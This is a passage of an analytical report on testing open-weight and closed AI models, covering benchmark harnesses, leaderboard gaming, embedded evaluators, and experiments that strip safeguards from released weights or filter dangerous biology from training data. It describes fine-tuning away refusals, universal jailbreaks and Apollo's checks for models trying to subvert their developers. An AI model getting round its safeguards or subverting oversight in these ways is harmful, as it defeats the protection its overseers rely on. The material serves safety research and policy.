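*Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026) ran into several of these difficulties when it repeated FeedbackEval, a test of how well models repair faulty code after receiving feedback. Two of the research questions alone required 394 tasks, each with four kinds of feedback and two models, or more than 3,000 requests. The replicators report missing experimental details, variable behaviour from the services and costs that limit who can do such work. They recommend that future replications report confidence intervals to show how much of a gap chance could explain. The provider was due to retire one of the models, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, during the project, so the replicators had to finish testing it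 before then. Once a provider switches off a model, nobody can repeat the original study or the replication.

### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score compares the player's efficiency with that of human testers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for one closed model under two harnesses, on games that the organisation doesn't publish:

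| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harnesses differ in what the model retains. Under the Standard harness, Astra keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter preserves its hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction, which condenses a long conversation so that the model can continue. Astra scored 34 points higher with the adapter and no reasoning effort than without the adapter at maximum effort. The best adapter run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

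Both figures are valid. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different companies under the same minimal conditions, and the adapter to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. The adapter figure is more useful to a buyer who will use those features, but someone comparing two companies' models needs the Standard figure unless both models had their own adapters.

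OpenAI had already argued for its own settings in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), by OpenAI's Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders, examines the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept losing information it had learned about each game. When they retained the reasoning and used compaction instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in higher scores, but others can run the same comparison while the model remains on sale, because the games are public and the settings are available to paying customers.

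Both models are closed, but outsiders could still learn why the scores differed because they knew how each harness worked. In this case a published harness was more useful than published weights would have been. However, ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it can show that preserving it helps but not what information that reasoning contains.

Readers can easily misread a score if they don't know which harness produced it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's score.

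### Retesting a closed service

Michaelov and colleagues separate the difficulty of retesting closed models into a versioning problem and a credit assignment problem.

A provider can change a model without changing its name. ChatGPT's behaviour shifts regularly, and OpenAI hasn't always announced the changes. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers on which the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 differed by up to 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Researchers can no longer investigate the GPT-3.5 result because neither version is available. A provider could largely solve this problem by letting users select an exact version and guaranteeing that it would stay available and unchanged. Reporting the date of a test helps less, since it mainly tells readers when not to expect the same result.

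The credit assignment problem is that a closed model's answers come from a whole system, and outsiders can't tell which part produced them. The provider may add hidden instructions to the user's request, filter the answer or search the web. It may also use several models, sending easy questions to a cheap one and hard questions to an expensive one, or switching to a fallback when the main model doesn't answer. If the system's score falls, a change in any of these parts could be responsible.

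One fair reply is that an index should measure the service, because that is what customers buy. Michaelov and colleagues partly agree. They think researchers could evaluate closed models as complete products if the versions stayed fixed, though outsiders could not then say why one product beat another. The problem arises when people treat the score as a property of the model, or compare it with the score of an open-weight model that ran without the additions. The open-weight model might lose because it had no web search.

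Outside testers sometimes can't score a model because it refuses the tasks. According to TNW's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, consistent refusals kept the nonprofit SaferAI from finishing a cybersecurity test of Claude Opus 4.7. SaferAI could run the test on GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse such requests from the public, but the refusals leave its underlying capability unmeasured, which matters if someone later finds a way around them.

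Public testing of closed models is still possible despite these obstacles. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examined how published papers used open and closed models. Researchers who used closed models did almost nothing but prompt them and study the answers, which is enough to assess many capabilities and safety behaviours. Most studies that fine-tuned a model or examined its internal calculations needed the weights. Open weights therefore offer the greatest advantage when testers want to know what a modified model can do or how a model arrives at an answer.

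### Private entries on a public leaderboard

A test open to everyone can still favour some of the companies taking part. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) audited Chatbot Arena, then the most influential public ranking of language models. A visitor to the site types a request, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operators convert the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one competitor beats another depends on the difference between their scores. On the conventional scale, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes, and a 17-point lead about 52%.

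The method assumes that each published score is an unbiased sample of how the model performs, but Singh and colleagues found that a few companies could enter several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. In data from January to March 2025, they traced 27 private entries to Meta before its Llama 4 release, 10 to Google, and none to academic laboratories.

Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even if all the entries are equally good, because each score depends partly on luck and the highest probably benefited from it. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice without telling the operators. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a company that could withdraw the lower score would have gained from ordinary noise. If those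 are the usual 95% margins, the best of 27 identical entries would score on average about 20 points above its true level. When Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model, they scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models ranked between them.

The direction of the bias is certain, but not its size. The paper also simulates the gain, which it gives as about 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. These figures can't both be right for the same simulation, because testing more variants can't lower the expected best score.

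Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of their models appeared in fewer contests than closed rivals. Cohere asked the operators about this in November 2024, and the next month the operators published a policy promising a consistent rate for all models. Singh and colleagues say they continued to see disparities. They accept private testing as a legitimate way for a company to try out a model before release without revealing whose it is, but they object to offering it to only some companies and letting those companies hide bad scores. They recommend a public limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and permanent publication of every score.

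Open weights would not have prevented any of this. Llama 4 was an open-weight release, but the public could download only the published models, not the private variants that Meta had tried. The Arena also doesn't guarantee that the public can use the version on its leaderboard. Open-weight developers had reason to complain too, because the operators had stopped showing 205 of 243 models without notice, and 64% of those 205 were open-weight or fully open-source. The official list of retired models had only 47 entries. An outsider could retest the open models by other means but couldn't recreate the missing votes.

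### Leaked questions, secret questions and late results

Critics of public testing have several objections that open weights can't fully resolve. The best known is that developers can train on published questions. To measure how much this kind of preparation can help, Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model several times with the same training budget, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, which draws on the same sort of requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. Training on similar questions therefore seems to be enough to double a score without making the model much better in general.

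Keeping test questions secret makes it harder to train models on them, but the public then has to trust whoever holds the questions. ARC Prize deals with this by publishing some games and keeping others secret. Outsiders can practise the whole procedure on the public games, and a model that does far better on those than on the secret ones has probably trained on the public games.

Open weights also help testers keep their questions secret. Singh and colleagues note that companies serving their own models in the Arena receive every prompt sent to those models, whereas a tester can run an open-weight model privately. The questions can then stay out of training data for longer, although other outsiders can't repeat the test without them.

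Tests of dangerous capabilities are harder to share. A complete public test of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon might have to include the correct steps, which would help the people it was meant to guard against. Testers can instead publish their method, the number of questions and the overall scores, and give the full test to another qualified group. Only a few trusted teams can then repeat the test, and advocates of public testing would have to accept that for some of the most serious risks.

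Timing may be the most serious difficulty, because the public can't test a model before its release. Open-weight models are the easiest to check after release, but they can't be recalled if a test finds a problem, so checking them before release matters more than it does for other models.

### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to admit embedded evaluators, who can start earlier than people who download a model's weights and can investigate questions that the weights alone can't answer. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions, whether models have attempted this during internal use, and whether anyone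 could detect such attempts in the models' reasoning. They need training records and internal logs as well as the finished model to answer these questions.

The table compares their position with that of public testers.

| | Public tester of an open-weight model | Public tester of a closed model | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| When testing can start | After release | After release | Before release, including during training |
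| Access to the model | Weights, architecture and internal calculations | Usually only its answers | Set by agreement; METR sees many of Anthropic's internal systems, but not model architecture |
| Access to training | Whatever the developer has published | Whatever the developer has published | Set by agreement; Apollo gets selected checkpoints, data and records from OpenAI |
| Access to staff | None | None | Discussions with researchers |
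| Freedom to publish | Needs no approval from the developer | Needs no approval from the developer | Subject to redactions, and in some cases to approval |
| Who can repeat the work | Anyone with the computing power, if the test is public too | Customers, while the same version is available | Only people with similar access |

Anthropic's arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, is the most generous that either company has described. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported in October that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. People who download an open-weight model do get its architecture, so public testers can see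 something that METR's embedded evaluators cannot, although the embedded evaluators see more in most other respects.

The harder negotiations were about publication. Early in October, both companies were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, according to Reuters' sources for *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Under the terms Anthropic announced on 15 October, it can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may object to them publicly without revealing what it had to remove. Evaluators with less access have less freedom to publish. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing part of an Anthropic risk report, needs the company's approval.

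Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

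In an earlier case, METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety testing for gpt-oss, an open-weight model, before its release. METR wanted to mention how a published OpenAI paper differed from an earlier draft, because the difference bore on how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations. OpenAI considered the drafts confidential and asked METR to remove the reference. METR did so and told readers about the change. It says its conclusions stayed the same, but readers couldn't judge OpenAI's response to that recommendation for themselves.

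Payment also affects how much trust an embedded evaluator deserves. METR's *Featured Research* states that it takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will directly pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Developers also choose their evaluators, so even an unpaid evaluator may worry about not being invited back.

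A public tester with open weights has none of these conflicts, and readers who doubt its results can repeat the tests. Its tests are better evidence of how a released model behaves, but it can't investigate an incident inside a company or find out what a developer knew before release. Embedded evaluators are better placed to examine how a company trained the model and uses it internally. Neither can replace the other, so advocates of open weights need a further argument if they want public tests to replace negotiated limits.

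### Whether open-weight developers run the tests

The case for openness also depends on what developers do in practice. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that existing evaluation practices mostly suit closed models and fail to account for risks specific to open weights. They propose "proportional evaluation" approaches to correct this. They reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one fulfilled the approaches numbered PE1 to PE4 and most fulfilled none.

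The count is hard to reconcile with the idea that open release brings rigorous testing. It doesn't show that the other 36 families are dangerous, because Paskov and colleagues were judging evaluation practices against a standard they had just proposed, and a small model may pose little risk even if its developer tested it poorly.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, explains a weakness in the tests that developers of open-weight models had typically reported, which measured how often a model refused unsafe requests. Such a test can be reproducible and still miss the main danger, because it examines only the released version and not the versions attackers could make from it. OpenAI therefore tried to estimate the worst a determined attacker could do with gpt-oss before it published the weights.

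Few others appear to have done anything similar. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) examined disclosures by leading open-weight developers and found no sign that they had comprehensively tested what their models could do with the safeguards removed. DeepSeek, one of the most prominent, reported no safety evaluations for R1 or its other models. Developers may test more than they publish, but outsiders can't repeat or criticise unpublished tests.

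METR's review of gpt-oss shows that better practice is possible, but that outside advice has limits. By METR's count, OpenAI carried out 8 of 17 recommendations, including 5 of the 6 METR considered most urgent. It followed most of the advice on how to draw out the model's full capabilities, but only 2 of the 6 suggestions for additional evaluations.

Open weights make reproducible tests possible but do not make developers run them. Testing costs money and can delay a release, and developers can publish the weights without it. Outsiders can do some of the testing afterwards, as SaferAI did with GLM-5.2, if they have the computing power and funding. An evaluation that could change the decision to release has to happen before the weights are published, so it must be done by the developer or by someone the developer gives access to.

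## Experiments on misuse and on safeguards in released models

Critics of open weights argue that a release moves risk from the developer to everyone else. Hardly anyone disputes the part of this argument about who can still act once the weights are public. The dispute is over how much harm follows, which researchers have begun to measure by attacking models, training models that lack dangerous knowledge, and watching novices work in a laboratory.

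### Who can act after a release

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer monitor how people use the model or withdraw it. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) notes that this loss is permanent. Other people may take over those tasks, or nobody may do them.

If someone discovers a month after release that a model gives useful help with a serious crime, the developer of a closed model can search its logs for people who asked for that help, close their accounts, filter similar requests and move every customer to a corrected version. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but the old one still works, and a criminal has no reason to switch. Hosting companies can filter what passes through their own services. Outside those services, protection depends on those who can make the crime harder to commit or less damaging, such as the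 police, the intended victim or a software company that needs to fix a flaw.

| Task | Closed model | Open-weight model on a hosting service | Open-weight model on the user's own machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test it before release | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Notice misuse | Developer or licensed host | Hosting company | Only the user, until the effects appear |
| Block a dangerous request | Developer or licensed host | Hosting company, if it runs filters | Only the user |
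| Correct a weakness | Developer, for every customer | Developer can offer a new version; the host decides whether to use it | Developer can offer a new version; the user decides whether to use it |
| Cut off a user | Developer or licensed host | Hosting company, though the user can go elsewhere | Nobody |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Hosting company, from its own service only | Nobody |
| Limit the damage from an attack | Targets, police and others, with the developer's help | Targets, police and others, with the host's help | Targets, police and others |

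A developer keeps some influence over a model after releasing its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that hosting companies know which models they run, so a developer may be able to arrange some monitoring with them. The developer can also ask download sites to stop distributing a model. Neither measure affects copies on people's own computers, which they can pass on to others.

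The controls on a closed model also help only to the extent that they stop misuse. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks (prompting methods that get past a model's safeguards on many kinds of request) for every system it tested, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. Some systems were much harder to jailbreak than others, usually because their developers had put more effort into defending them. Releasing a model's weights removes these controls, but the added risk depends on how well they worked and how much harm the model could do.

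### The marginal-risk framework

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor and his 24 co-authors, several of whom worked for organisations that publish or promote open models, proposed a way to assess it for one kind of misuse at a time:

1. **Threat.** Name the misuse, how someone would carry it out, who would do it and what resources they would have.
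2. **Existing risk.** Estimate how much of this harm happens, or could happen, without open models.
3. **Existing defences.** List what already protects people, including technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
4. **Added risk.** Look for evidence that open models make the misuse easier or more common, or that they get past those defences.
5. **Cost of defending.** Ask how easily people could adapt old defences or build new ones, perhaps with the help of the same models.
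6. **Uncertainty.** State the assumptions, such as how fast models will improve.

In early 2024, Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk of open models as low for finding software vulnerabilities, because they knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to automate this work. Automated tools for it existed long before language models, and defenders use them too. Kapoor and colleagues rated the marginal risk as considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Photo-editing software had made such images possible for years, but open image models let people without any skill produce them, the models run on an ordinary laptop, and real victims had already come forward.

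Kapoor and colleagues based their low rating for cyberattacks on the assumptions that defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. These assumptions may no longer hold. Models have become far more capable since 2024, and the attacks of 2026 are better evidence on whether the assumptions hold than a judgment from 2024.

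When Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, they found six incomplete. A study might show, for example, that a model could explain something dangerous, but not check whether a web search would have explained it too. They stress that an incomplete study may still be correct, but can't establish an increase in risk by itself.

How much an open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse also depends on what it is compared with. It might give a person little more than they could find on the internet, but much more than they could get from a closed model with working safeguards. Advocates of open weights tend to prefer the comparison with the internet, and their critics the comparison with closed models. Kapoor and colleagues accept both, provided that nobody assumes the closed model's safeguards work.

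The framework can't be used on its own to decide whether to release a model, because it has no step for weighing the benefits of release against the added risk. It also can't account for unforeseen kinds of harm.

### How small additions can sum to a large one

A low marginal risk can mislead if each developer measures it against the latest release. Suppose ten open-weight models come out one after another, each 8% more useful to an attacker than the one before. Every developer can truthfully report a small increase, but the increases compound (1.08^10 ≈ 2.16), so the tenth model is more than twice as useful to an attacker as the best model available before the first release.

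In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) warn that a series of releases could bring open models to a high or critical level of danger without any clear jump. They recommend considering absolute risk, meaning what the model makes possible in total, as well as marginal risk. A similar problem arises when two companies have comparable unreleased models. Each can argue that its own release will add no risk once the other's is out, and both may publish.

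Marginal risk is still the right measure for some decisions. If an equivalent model is already available to download, a company that holds its own model back prevents very little harm. A government rule for all developers affects the whole series of releases, so it would need either a fixed point of comparison, such as the models available on a certain date, or an absolute threshold.

### OpenAI's worst-case version of gpt-oss

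Further training can remove the safeguards in released weights, and UK AISI says this can be done quickly and cheaply. Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI therefore built the kind of model it feared an attacker could make from it. It assumed the attacker would have technical expertise and millions of dollars for computing, but not the means to train a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers produced private versions of the larger gpt-oss model that no longer refused requests and were as capable as they could make them in biology or cybersecurity.

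OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states the two questions the company wanted to answer. The first, about absolute risk, was whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" capability threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The second, about marginal risk, was whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

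Wallace and colleagues compared the modified model with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals for the biology tests. The results were as follows:

- **Written questions on biological threats.** The released gpt-oss scored zero on one test because it refused to answer. The modified model scored above the approximate expert level of 20%.
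- **Finding errors in laboratory procedures.** The modified model remained below the expert level, even though the researchers had trained it specifically for this task.
- **Comparison with o3 in biology.** The modified model was one point better on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and worse on OpenAI's other tests.
- **Outside tests.** On four tests from SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit, it performed about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.
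- **Cybersecurity.** The extra training made little difference. All versions scored below o3, and in simulated computer networks every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the modified model did not reach High in either field. The company also found that on most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

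That second finding is weaker than it appears. The modified gpt-oss was generally the strongest open-weight model in biology, but Wallace and colleagues compared it with rivals as their developers had released them, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with those rivals. A fair comparison would have used modified versions of all four models, and nobody ran one.

The study has other limits. OpenAI wanted to release the model and ran most of the tests itself, although it brought in SecureBio and described the weaknesses of its methods at length. Wallace and colleagues used relatively small training sets and simple tools, so a better-equipped attacker might have achieved more. Most of the tests were written questions on harmless topics that stand in for dangerous ones, and none involved a person in a laboratory. The results apply only to models from mid-2025, and Wallace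 and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

OpenAI had also cut the amount of biology in gpt-oss's training data by about half. To see whether this had helped, the researchers removed the refusals from gpt-oss and from o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without this reduction, and compared the two. They did about equally well in biology, so the cut was apparently not enough to remove gpt-oss's knowledge of the subject.

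### Models that never learned the dangerous material

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues at EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford tried to remove nearly all of the relevant text from the training data. A simple program searched hundreds of millions of documents for terms connected with biological threats and flagged the roughly 8% that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, the researchers discarded every flagged document. In a milder version, a second program checked the flagged documents from the last phase of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

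They then trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, one on the unfiltered text and the others on filtered text. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used a public set of questions on related but harmless biology. Choosing the longest of the four answers was right 46% of the time, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on general knowledge and reasoning did not noticeably fall.

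To test whether the effect of filtering would last, O'Brien and colleagues trained the filtered models on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats, in up to 10,000 steps. The models still performed well below the unfiltered one on the subject. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model has learned the material, had typically failed within a few hundred steps. Some of those safeguards also failed after harmless training on encyclopedia articles, which left the filtered models unchanged. Many people fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary work and could remove a safeguard without meaning to.

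The attack's ten thousand steps took only about 17 hours on two advanced chips, and O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can run a hundred steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training material would be harder to get than computing power. The question set and related documents they used had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to produce, and genuinely dangerous material should be harder to assemble.

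Filtering fails when someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only with the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when given the summaries. A second kind of safeguard made the models worse at using such documents, but none of the defences held when someone both trained the model further and supplied documents.

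The researchers reply that an attacker who can find the right document could read it without a model. This is a good reply if the document is clear enough to follow. But a novice may not understand a technical paper, and a model that had never learned the subject might still help by explaining the paper.

It is also uncertain whether the method would work on the strongest open-weight models. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to TechInformed, about 400 times as many as the models in this experiment. A much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from the science left in its training data. The experimental models handled only text, were not trained as assistants, and answered factual questions but did not plan or carry out tasks. O'Brien and colleagues designed both the defence and the attacks, and they accept that other attacks might do better. They studied only biology,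 and they suspect that filtering suppresses specific knowledge better than it does general tendencies, such as producing abusive text.

### Modules that a developer can delete

Filtering also produces only one model with a fixed set of abilities, as Anthropic points out. A company that wanted to offer advanced virology to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else would have to train two models. The modular training that Amodei mentioned in July is an attempt to get the same result from a single training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) developed the method at AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic and describe it in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*.

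One method adds a small module to each layer of the model for every sensitive subject before training. When the model learns from a virology text, training updates the virology modules more often than the general weights, and sometimes leaves the general weights unchanged. Most of the specialised knowledge therefore ends up in those modules. Deleting the virology modules later leaves a model that performs much like one that never saw the virology texts.

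Roland and colleagues scored each model against a baseline trained on all the data. A model's score in a subject is the fraction of the baseline's training completed when the baseline predicted text in that subject equally well. A score of 1.0 means the model matches the fully trained baseline, and 0.5 means it matches the baseline halfway through training. Ideally, a model scores near 1.0 in general subjects and low in the subject the developer has removed.

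They ran three main experiments:

- A model with 26 million parameters learned from two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. Deleting a module had almost the same effect as training a new model without that topic.
- Models with 800 million parameters learned from web text, code and scientific papers, with small amounts of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialist code. One modular model could take the place of five separately filtered ones. It also resisted attempts to restore the deleted knowledge, whereas a method that suppresses knowledge after training failed almost completely.
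- Seven models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters tested the effect of size. The larger the model, the further it fell behind the baseline in virology once the module was gone.

The last result is relative to each model's baseline. In absolute terms, the larger models were still better at the removed subject than the smaller ones. If the danger begins at a fixed level of skill, a very large model might exceed that level even after losing most of its baseline's knowledge of the subject.

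Modular training has an advantage over filtering when developers don't know what every document contains. When Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of their data, the modular model still isolated the sensitive subjects better than the alternatives, including filtering. This could matter a great deal for real training data, which nobody has fully labeled.

A developer could use the method for an open release by publishing the weights without the sensitive modules and keeping the complete model on its own service. If the download included the modules, users could leave them switched on. Documents supplied to the model might still make up for the missing knowledge, as they did with the filtered models.

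Roland and colleagues call the work preliminary, and Anthropic has not applied it to its production models. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into an assistant that follows instructions. They mainly measure how well a model predicts text, which is only an indirect measure of whether it could help someone commit a crime. They name the AI Alignment Foundation as their funder, but two of them work at Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in selling different levels of access. The team has published its code, so others can check the results.

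### Novices in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) measured what people could do with a model, whereas the experiments above all measure models' knowledge. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston with little or no laboratory experience and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet without any AI tools. The other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

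For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked with a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. The main measure, chosen in advance, was how many participants completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

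| Outcome | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, among people who attended nearly all sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in the core sequence could easily have arisen by chance. The AI group did better at growing cells, but the difference was statistically significant only among regular attenders. The AI group also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a substantial benefit, with a modest benefit the most likely.

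The trial was too small to answer its main question because the tasks proved so hard. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the sequence, and a survey of specialists and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. At success rates as low as the actual ones, a study would need about 320 people in each group, four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not show that AI access had no effect.

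Some other observations help explain the modest effect. The models often produced incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching. Over time, participants with access to AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

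Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they never combined the tasks into a complete project. They had four hours of training in using AI, and more experienced users might have got more out of the technology. Two funders, Sentinel Bio and the industry body Frontier Model Forum, had representatives on the study's advisory board. The funders gave advice but had no authority over the design.

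The trial also did not compare open and closed models. It is still relevant to open weights because switching off the classifiers made the closed models somewhat more like those a person could download. But it used models from mid-2025, with GPT-5 available only for the last two weeks, and open-weight models have since surpassed most of them.

### Government tests of open-weight models in 2026

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) that this open-weight model, released in June, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers, so Z.ai could not have adjusted it during the test.

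CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive questions about biology. The model answered them less often than the other Chinese models in the test but much more often than the American ones, and its answers contained more relevant detail than the American models' answers. Public jailbreaks often made the answers less detailed. In cybersecurity, the model refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but never refused the ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack on a software flaw. Its safeguards seem to respond more to the wording of a request than to the harm the work could do.

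The biology test recorded whether the model answered and how much detail it gave, but not whether the answer was correct, so the results do not measure biological danger. CAISI did not test a version with its safeguards removed, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

UK AISI and CAISI later tested Kimi K3 jointly. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model helped with developing attacks and with offensive cyber operations without refusing. It scored higher than GLM-5.2 on attacking software flaws, according to CAISI, but well below the best American models. The institutes ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. They had also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, according to TechInformed, so the comparison shows which models were more capable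 but not which would have given an ordinary customer more help.

### What remains open about biology

The safeguard experiments consistently show that teaching a model to refuse offers little protection once an attacker has the weights, and that knowledge a model never learned is much harder to restore than knowledge it has learned to withhold. Mowshowitz's claim that nobody can make a dangerous open model safe is therefore well supported for models that rely on refusals, but unproven for models that never learned the dangerous knowledge. The experiments in which that second safeguard held used small models, and the attacks that defeated it supplied the missing knowledge from outside.

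If filtering or modular training works on large models, it could make open weights safer for the public, but it could also restrict some of the most valuable scientific uses, which advocates of open weights may not like. The virology left out of a released model also helps people design vaccines. A university that needed it would have to ask the developer for the complete model, and the developer would again decide who gets access.

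The evidence on how much AI helps with biological work is harder to reconcile. UK AISI reports that models now exceed its expert baseline on open-ended biology and chemistry questions by up to 60%, and are up to 90% better than experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. In a trial by Hong and colleagues, AI gave novices at most a modest benefit when they did the laboratory work themselves. Both findings can be correct, because even if a model answers expert questions very well, a novice may not know what to ask, recognise a mistake in the answer or have the manual skill to use it. People with laboratory experience might therefore gain much more than the participants in the trial, which excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on practice in the main techniques.

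Even an accurate figure for novices would leave out part of the risk, because access to a capable model may also make more people try. Hong and colleagues could not measure this effect because they paid people to attempt the tasks. If a model raised the success rate by 40% and also doubled the number of attempts, there would be 2.8 times as many successful attempts. Nobody has a good estimate of either number for real attackers.

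None of the experiments gave the same model both to attackers and to people developing vaccines or detecting outbreaks, so Amodei's fear that biology favours the attacker still rests on an argument about how long defence takes. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that information may not be the main obstacle to a biological attack, and that the strongest protection might come at later stages. This fits Zuckerberg's preference for regulating physical materials. If Zuckerberg is right, a society with better controls on materials could tolerate more capable open models, and whether a given model is acceptable to release could change from year to year.

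## Measurements of how far open-weight models lag

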